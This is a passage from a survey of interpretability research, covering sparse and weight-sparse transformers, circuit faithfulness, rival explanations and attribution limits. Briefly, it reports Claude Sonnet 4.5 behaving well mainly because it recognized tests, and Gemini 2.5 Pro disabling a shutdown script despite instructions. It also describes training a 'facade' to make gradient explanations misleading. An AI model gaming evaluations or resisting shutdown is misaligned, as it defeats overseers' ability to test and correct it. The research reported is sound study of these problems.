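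But Elhage and colleagues had to add a normalization step to keep performance up, and this step rescales a layer's outputs when all of them are small. SoLU can therefore shrink a feature spread thinly over many neurons, and the normalization can then enlarge it again. They suspected that their models had hidden some features this way, and warned that someone who looked only at the readable neurons might wrongly think they had seen everything. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) similarly conclude that lower activity can mask polysemantic neurons without removing them.

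### Setting almost every weight to zero

SoLU discourages a model from spreading information across many neurons but doesn't prevent it, because small activations can still carry information. A weight of exactly zero transmits nothing, so in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero.

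The models are small transformers, most with eight layers, trained on Python code written by GPT-4 models. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with full matrices and steadily reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. The optimizer still computed updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if its update was large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

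Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. Spreading a concept over fifty channels would require fifty connections for every neuron that uses the concept, and the model has few available. Sparsity also makes individual channels more likely to have a meaning, because it favours some sets of axes over others. Rotating the activation space is harmless in an ordinary transformer, but in a sparse one it would generally fill the matrices with nonzero weights.

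To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. For each task, they pruned the model by deleting as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one read from or write to a residual channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They deleted a node by freezing its value at its average over the training data, so that it no longer responded to the input.

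The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with the same pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues instead deleted only the circuit's nodes from the full model, it performed far worse on the task.

### Two circuits in full

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps.

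The first feed-forward layer writes to two channels at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it records where the string opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is constant, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark and copies its type to that token. A positive value then raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

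The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total, 9 of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the mechanism without the task. Some, but not all, of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

In the second task, the model must close an unfinished list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. An attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. A second head makes the model output a double bracket if this average exceeds a threshold.

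An average over all tokens is a poor way to count. Suppose an opening bracket scores 1 and every other token scores 0. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens averages 0.1, and a flat list of the same length with one opening bracket averages 0.05, so a threshold between these values separates the two lists. If the nested list grows to 80 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.025, and the circuit misclassifies it as flat.

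Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the unpruned model. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list error, so the mechanism may not be unique to sparse models.

These predictions are better evidence than the diagrams, since a tidy diagram can show a mechanism that the model doesn't use. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they picked because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even the bracket counter is less tidy than its description. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out another 59 components with 1,217 connections. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

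### Whether the model uses the pruned circuit

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two pronoun tasks, but the advantage was weaker on a question-mark task. Drori then asked whether the circuits describe the models they came from.

In one test, he pruned a model for a nonsensical task in which the correct word after a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. So pruning can create a mechanism by choosing what to delete, and a small, accurate circuit is not enough to show that the model already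 worked that way.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names had opposite genders in all the pruning examples, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still usually right, giving the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been using only the second rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits followed only the second rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so anyone relying on them would predict the opposite of what the model usually does in those cases.

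Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. He also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but he suspects they were less faithful, so the problem may be milder in OpenAI's circuits. The objection doesn't apply to the bracket counter, because its predictions held for the unpruned model. A reader commenting on Drori's post proposes a more general remedy, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which supposedly irrelevant nodes to delete. A circuit that works only because of a lucky combination of deletions should fail this test.

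### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, published by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim in July 2026, examines whether one short rule can describe when a single weight matters across all the model's normal inputs. Their method does not require pruning.

For each weight in a sample from the feed-forward layers, researchers set the weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. Another language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

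To score a rule, they compared three changes to the model. Removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by some amount. Restoring it only where the rule is true should undo most of that rise, and they call the share undone the recovery. Restoring it only where the rule is false should undo very little, and they call this share the inverse. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units. Restoring it only where the rule is true leaves a rise of 1, and restoring it only elsewhere leaves a rise of 8. Recovery is then 0.9, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. The second condition is needed because a rule that was true everywhere would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

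A rule might also fit accidents in the text that produced it, so they tested each one on new text. In their strictest test, the average score over ten new samples had to be both high enough and reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights. The percentages below are shares of the nonzero weights in each sample:

| Model | Same text | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
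| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Between them, sparsity raises the strict rate about sixfold. Pythia-70m was trained on general text and the model from Gao and colleagues on Python, so differences other than sparsity may affect that comparison. The study's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the strict rates.

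When other language models wrote the rules, the order of the four models stayed the same, but the rates changed by as much as 30 percentage points, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap. Most rules concern only the current token. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their rules can't express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so some weights may fail only because the rule language is too limited. A reader can also learn from the rules when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

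In one neuron that responds to numbers, nine input weights each received a separate rule, several of them for numbers with a particular count of digits. No one could come nearly this close to reading an ordinary transformer from its weights. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the most readable model failed the strict test.

### The cost

Gao and colleagues measured capability by pretraining loss and readability by the size of the circuits. Setting more parameters to zero, with the total number fixed, made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because there are more possible places for connections and fewer connections at each neuron. Longer training generally improved predictions but enlarged the circuits, so it doesn't remove the trade-off between capability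 and readability.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix make it hard to use a chip's fastest units. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Gao and colleagues see room for better software and training methods but argue that even specialized chips could never run sparse networks as efficiently as dense ones, because every remaining weight needs its own route.

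They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a challenge that Barez and colleagues still list in their 2026 survey. By comparison, GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. In a separate note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that weight sparsity guarantees that there are no interference weights but "comes at a terrible cost". He accepts the drawback of having to train a new model in order to get clean circuits. He sees sparse models mainly as a way to study ordinary ones, a more modest aim than Rudin's.

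### Why readability might have to cost something

Critics of SoLU argued that if a network benefits from superposition, limiting each neuron to one feature to make it interpretable would force the network to drop some features, so it should predict worse than an unconstrained network of the same size. If a constrained model appears to lose no accuracy, it may well still represent the extra features somewhere else. Adding neurons would not end the problem either, because a network can always divide concepts more finely and gain a little accuracy each time.

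The penalty can be large, as in the toy network that had to fit three rare features into two dimensions, but adding a third dimension would remove that network's error. The objection is therefore convincing for a model of fixed size, and the practical dispute is about how much larger a readable model has to be.

Korznikov and colleagues tried to measure this by limiting active neurons instead of weights. They trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of the feed-forward layers and the number of neurons, K, that could be active at each token. With M as the ratio of a feed-forward layer's width to that of the residual stream, the loss approximately followed

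loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

By this formula, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. They take this as a sign that readable models need not predict worse. But both models in this comparison are already sparse. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer, of which 8 are active, and it matched the loss of a dense model with 1,024. The readable model therefore needed eight times the width of the dense one, though much of the extra computation might be avoidable because so few neurons are active.

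The sparse model was considerably more readable. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each sampled neuron, then used it to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 61% for the dense model with equal loss, and 67% for a dense model of equal width. Guessing would give 50%. Extra width alone therefore explains little of the improvement.

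A dense layer with 1,024 neurons learned to imitate a sparse layer with 8,192 fairly accurately, but each dense neuron drew most of its activity from a mixture of about 150 sparse ones. This supports both sides of the dispute, since fitting the same function into fewer neurons made it hard to read, but a readable version of it already existed.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, place a module between the transformer and its output matrix. They train the module to represent more than 33,000 labelled concepts, with a separate part for whatever the labels miss. The contributions to a token's score add up, so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept changed it. They report that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stayed the same across models whose training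 compute ranged over three orders of magnitude. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

The scaling evidence does not fully support the slogan. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, the fixed set of concepts hurts the smallest models most, which makes the larger ones seem to catch up faster than they do. Their estimates of the loss a model would reach at unlimited scale are also very uncertain. A more basic limitation is that the transformer beneath the module is still an ordinary one. For the film review, the module might show that a concept like "negative opinion" raised the score of "negative", but not how the earlier layers got that concept from "boring". This kind of readability may add little to the loss because it requires less of the model than a complete circuit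 does.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether ordinary networks need redesigning. They find that ordinary feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. If a few neurons are enough to trace a behaviour, ordinary training may already provide part of the benefit of sparse training. But a small circuit can still be hard to read if it contains polysemantic neurons.

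### Bridges to ordinary models

Another reply is that sparse models can help explain dense ones, even if they continue to require a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense model that is already trained, and connect the two with bridges. Before each attention and feed-forward part, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts in the opposite direction. Training penalizes inaccurate conversions. It also penalizes hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, when their predictions differ from the dense model's.

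In the main test, Gao and colleagues took the sparse model's channel for whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and carried the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines starting with "while" from lines starting with "return". The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was smaller.

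Both tests use four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. Each test shows that a direction found through the sparse model can change the dense model's output, but researchers can already find such directions with sparse autoencoders. Neither test shows that the dense model gets from the quotation mark to its answer by the same steps as the sparse model, so the sparse model may not be a faithful explanation of the dense one. Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as text involving deception, in which case bridges could still save a great deal of computation.

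### A test of whether the cost can be small

To find out whether sparse models can be made to need little extra computation, someone would have to train sparse and dense models at a series of sizes, match them by loss, and compare the computation needed by the two models in each pair. The series would have to go well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A reasonable target would be the level of GPT-3, up to which Gao and colleagues propose building readable models.

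Showing that the sparse models are readable would require a stricter test than circuit size. Researchers could use a circuit to predict how the unpruned model will behave on new inputs, then check those predictions, as they did with the long lists. They could choose the tasks at random instead of for their simplicity. An adversary could delete the parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation, which should also expose features hidden in the way SoLU's critics feared.

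If the ratio of computation fell from hundreds to a small constant and the circuits still passed, the claim that capable language models have to be opaque would lose most of its support. If the ratio stayed in the hundreds, or if circuits began to fail as the models learned harder tasks, sparse models would be useful mainly as objects of study. Gao and colleagues allow for a worse outcome, in which capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, no amount of computation would make them readable.

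## The view that no single explanation is the right one

Even a model with only a few parts can have more than one explanation. When Drori repeatedly pruned one small story model, many of the resulting circuits reached the target loss with a rule that couldn't account for the full model's behaviour. Sceptics suspect that networks normally have several incompatible explanations that can pass every test researchers apply, so passing the tests doesn't make an explanation the right one.

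### Two ways to handle "not bad"

Suppose a small network uses two inputs to decide whether a phrase is negative. Input A is on if the phrase contains "bad" instead of "good", and input B is on if it contains "not". "Bad" and "not good" are negative, while "good" and "not bad" are not, so the output is on when exactly one input is on. This function is called exclusive or (XOR).

The network could compute this with one part that detects at least one of the words "not" and "bad", and another that detects both and suppresses the first. It could also use one part that detects "bad" without "not" and another that detects "not" without "bad", either of which could turn the output on.

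| Phrase | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "bad" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "not good" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both mechanisms give the same answer to every phrase, so an engineer can't distinguish them by testing the answers, but can by changing the network. If the engineer switches off the detector for both words, the network with the veto starts to classify "not bad" as negative. The other network has no such detector.

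Researchers can look for the difference by intervening on the network. They might run it on "not bad" but replace the activation of the supposed "A and B" detector with its value from a run on "bad". If the network uses the veto, the output should switch to negative. Four inputs give 16 such pairs of runs for each part of a proposed algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output, and a perfect score looks like strong evidence that the network runs that algorithm.

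### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether tests like this single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which made it small enough for a computer to go through all its circuits.

In one search, researchers ran every possible circuit in a network on its own, with the rest removed, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, accepting a label if some way of dividing the neuron's activations into "on" and "off" matched the gate. The circuits had about 536 valid sets of labels on average, or 45,543 in total.

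In the other search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect intervention interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues describe another network of the same shape in more detail, and its neurons can be labelled in more than one way. The activation of one first-layer neuron is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. If the threshold for counting the neuron as on is −0.003, it is on unless both inputs are on ("not both"). If the threshold is 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are off ("neither"). A second neuron in the same layer behaves similarly. Of the 24 valid interpretations of one circuit, half label the first neuron "not both" and the second "neither", and the other half swap the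 two labels.

The totals make some of these conflicts look more serious than they are. If descriptions weren't limited to on and off, one could state that both neurons' activations fall as more inputs turn on, and there would be no need to choose between labels. The first two interpretations on the list differ only in how the output neuron would respond to a combination of values that none of the four inputs produces. The circuit search also has the weakness that Drori found in pruning, which is that deleting the rest of a network can create a mechanism that the whole network doesn't use. The same algorithm can also fit two places without conflict if one layer computes a value and the next passes it on. The hardest result to dismiss is that two different algorithms both passed the intervention test perfectly.

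Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the searches found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation and that choosing the sparsest circuit wouldn't solve the problem, since an explanation with one extra node isn't obviously wrong.

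### The dispute over attention

Researchers had already argued about rival explanations of text models. It was common to highlight the words with the largest attention weights and present them as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice by changing the weights. Their main model was a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector at each word. A single attention layer then averages the vectors:

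h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

The weights α add up to one, and the model makes its prediction from h.

One film review in Jain and Wallace's data included the phrase "what a waste of time". The model attended strongly to "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 means certainly negative. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and found other attention weights that favored different words, including "was", but produced the same score. Randomly shuffling the original attention weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

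The formula suggests why the weights mattered so little. If all the vectors h₁ to h_T were identical, every set of weights would give the same average. A BiLSTM's vectors aren't identical, but each can contain information from the whole text, so the vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste". Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging. On film reviews from the website IMDb, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient scores was about 0.65 in the simpler model and 0.37 in the BiLSTM.

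Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had inserted the alternative attention weights by hand, separately for each text. In a working model, a trained component computes the weights, and nobody had shown that training could make it produce the alternatives. They also found it unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer, since the average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the model reduces them to one number. They argued that attention offers an explanation, and that finding another doesn't refute it.

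"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all by making all the attention weights equal. Performance hardly changed on two news datasets, so the paper excluded both from further tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On IMDb, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.902 to 0.879.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. Schematically, they minimized

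loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where λ sets how strongly training pushes the attention away from the original's. They did get models with similar predictions and different attention, though the attention differed less than when Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand.

As a further test, they gave the attention weights to a simple network that looks at each word without its neighbours. If the adversarial weights were as informative as the original ones, they should have helped this network equally. The F1 scores were as follows:

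| Source of the weights | IMDb reviews | Stanford film sentences | Anemia records |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.920 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.931 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.932 |

The original weights clearly identified more useful words on the film texts, but the adversarial weights did just as well on the anemia records. This test measures whether the weights point to informative words, not whether the model relied on them. A model trained to attend to uninformative words may be using the vectors at those positions.

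Both sides have a point. Jain and Wallace showed that changing a fixed model's attention weights can leave its output nearly unchanged, so the words that attention highlights are a poor guide to what would change the prediction. The adversarially trained models show that predictions alone don't determine attention, but they don't add a rival explanation of Jain and Wallace's model, because they are different models with different internal computations.

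How easily attention can change also depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training method failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), models trained with an additional masked-word objective were harder to imitate in this way. Moving the attention away from the original's generally changed predictions more than it did for ordinary models. Training can therefore reduce the number of rival explanations, which gives some support to people who want to build readability into models.

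### Gradients that point to the wrong words

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggests that anyone who wants faithful scores for input words should use methods designed to produce them, such as gradient methods, instead of attention. This is sensible, but people can alter a model to make its gradients misleading too.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues merged a classifier with a second network, which they call a facade. They trained the facade to have large gradients at words of their choice, such as "the" and "of", while barely affecting the predictions. The method worked on sentiment, inference and question answering tasks.

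A function can have steep slopes even if its value barely changes. For example, 0.001 × sin(10,000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. Adding such a function to a model's output barely changes the predictions but can completely change the gradient. This is easier with text because only a limited set of token vectors is used as input, so the added function can be steep at those points without changing the output there.

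This experiment meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's demand for a working model, because the misleading scores come from the model itself rather than being inserted by hand. But it doesn't produce two equally good explanations. The gradients correctly describe how the merged model responds to tiny changes in its token vectors, but it is a mistake to treat them as a measure of which words are necessary for its prediction. Deleting words should still reveal how the original classifier behaves, provided that the facade's output stays nearly constant on the shortened texts.

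### A limit on attributions that must add up

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, which applies even if nobody has tampered with the model. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its average output. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

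The proof also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough that a model's behaviour near one input puts few limits on its behaviour elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, for some models the scores are no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to small changes in a feature.

An invented example with a single feature shows why. Say that two models estimate the probability that a review is positive from its number of exclamation marks, and that zero to four marks are equally common:

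| Exclamation marks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model Q | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For a review with two exclamation marks, completeness requires a score of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 in both models. A third mark would raise P's output by 0.3 and lower Q's by 0.3. Both models get the same explanation, so a reader can't use it to predict the effect of another mark.

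The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, LIME or the deletion of one word at a time, because their scores don't have to add up to the total change. In the earlier example of "boring" and "ok", deleting each word separately gives scores of −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.4, while the total change was −0.3. These methods may still fail for other reasons, as gradients did with the facade. The theorem also doesn't cover circuits, and because it concerns the worst case, it doesn't show how often trained models resemble P and Q. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know about a model, then running it on changed inputs to find out, which would take one extra run for exclamation marks.

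### The case that there is something to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains an explanation that researchers can extract. They reason that a network that does well on data outside its training set must have learned regularities from its training data, and that its internal structure must contain them. If its representations corresponded to nothing in the world, they argue, its success would be a miracle. Philosophers of science use the same argument to defend belief in unseen entities such as electrons.

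They then apply the argument to the researchers' own explanations. An explanation that predicts the activations at each layer and the effects of interventions on them would be another miracle if it were far from the truth. They therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's steps to match the network's. The two mechanisms for "not bad" have the same outputs, so at most one can be explanatorily faithful to a network that computes only one.

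Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument about miracles is a good reason to expect structure in networks that generalize, but a weak reason to expect a unique description of it. They say that the ideal explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't establish this. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions. We therefore can't tell from the success of mechanics which one to believe.

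Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on what its readers already understand and want to do with it. Someone who wants rough control of a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety. The two explanations can differ without conflicting, because a rough account and a detailed one can both be true of the same mechanism. The rival algorithms for XOR are equally detailed, so a difference in detail can't reconcile them.

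### How to choose between candidates

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria for choosing between explanations. They begin with a disagreement between two research teams that had studied how networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The teams' explanations of the same model contradicted each other, though both seemed valid.

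Their criteria come from the philosophy of science. Accuracy on the data that an explanation was built from counts for something, but three others matter most when choosing between explanations. The first is fruitfulness, which is success on data that wasn't available when someone proposed the explanation. Simplicity is another, and the last is being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

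hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. If we take logarithms to base 2 and measure complexity in bits, an exception that makes the data eight times as probable is worth adding only if it costs less than three bits. This penalizes people who rescue a failing explanation with one special case after another.

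Fruitfulness can settle some disputes, as when tests on new sentences exposed the pruned circuits that misdescribed Drori's model. But testing new inputs can't distinguish the mechanisms for XOR, because they give the same output for every possible input. They can be told apart only if they make different predictions about activations or the effects of interventions.

Simplicity is harder to apply because it can be measured in several ways. Counting the parts an explanation mentions may rank explanations differently from counting the bits needed to write them down. For sparse autoencoders, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, replacing the usual count of active features with description length avoids unwanted feature splitting, gives a principled way to choose the dictionary size, and ensures a unique explanation. That would partly answer the complaint that the number of features depends on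 the dictionary size. But even if the rule always selects one dictionary, the network may not use that dictionary's features.

They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that the model's accuracy is at least some value. Checking every input always gives an exact guarantee, but it takes enormous computation and requires no understanding of the model. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a nearly as strong guarantee with much less computation. This is a stricter test than checking that the explanation agrees with the model on a sample of inputs, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

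### Doing without a unique answer

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that accepts several explanations as long as each is useful for prediction, control or decisions. They cite a debate about a method that finds a direction in activation space and changes the model's behaviour by altering activations along it. Critics objected that the change might work through a normally dormant pathway, in which case it would misrepresent how the model usually operates. Defenders replied that the method still predicts and controls the model's behaviour.

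The reply is fair if the goal is control. Someone steering a review classifier may not care whether the direction they use is the one the model normally relies on. The reply is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model has a particular flaw, or who plans to remove a component and needs to know what else will change. For "not bad", both mechanisms predict the answers equally well, but only the correct one predicts what happens after the engineer switches off the veto. Some researchers accept this restriction and ask only that explanations predict behaviour.

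### From tiny networks to large ones

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so the XOR counts don't carry over directly. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In its last layers, which had only three neurons each, they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these could extend any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so if the whole network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209. But the part they searched was almost as small as the XOR networks, so the result shows that a small part of a large network can have this ambiguity, without showing that it is typical of large networks.

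Another of their experiments suggests that the number of explanations might shrink in a language model. When they trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four gates. A language model does far more tasks with the same weights, which may allow fewer explanations. It also handles many more than four inputs, so researchers have more chances to find an input that rules out a candidate explanation. However, widening the networks multiplied the explanations, and a language model is much wider than five neurons.

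We don't know which effect is stronger in a language model. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. That seems fair when someone claims to have found the one circuit behind a behaviour, because Drori's misleading circuits came from a transformer trained on text. For larger models, researchers could search for a second explanation that passes the same tests, then look for an intervention for which the two predict different results.

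## The view that an explanation need only predict behaviour

A doctor who has read a model's explanation for a heart disease diagnosis may want to know whether the model would give the same diagnosis for a patient ten years younger. If the explanation lets her predict the answer, it is useful to her, even if several mechanisms could have produced that answer. Some researchers therefore judge explanations by what people can do with them and don't require a full account of the mechanism.

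### A change of plan at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes disappointment with progress towards that goal, both in the team's own work and in that of others. Some of its projects now start from a "North Star", an intermediate goal such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Because such goals usually concern future models, the researchers measure their progress on a "proxy task" that they can carry out on a current one. Other projects start from curiosity, and the researchers later look for a proxy task to check their findings. In both cases they try simple methods first, such as reading the chain of thought, and develop complicated ones only if these fail.

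The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The team now considers this a mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they predicted that a classifier built on a few sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders did help them discover features they hadn't thought to look for, such as ones that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place.

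Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

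In another case, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behaviour without examining its internals. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, it always complied.

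The team still aims to understand models, but it asks that any claim to understand one yield a prediction that could turn out false. This standard is broader than predicting answers to new questions, because the prediction may also concern the inside of the network. For instance, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

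A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely foresee the use of the most important discoveries, and gives Newton's and Darwin's as examples. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. They disagree about how researchers should spend their time, which leaves open whether an explanation that predicts well is a good one.

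### Measuring what an explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the predictive value of self-explanations. They built on simulatability, which is how well an observer who has seen an explanation can predict the model's answers on related inputs. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different second question, and predicts how the model will answer the second one. The observer makes this prediction once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. If a is the observer's accuracy, the normalized simulatability gain is

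NSG = (a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without)

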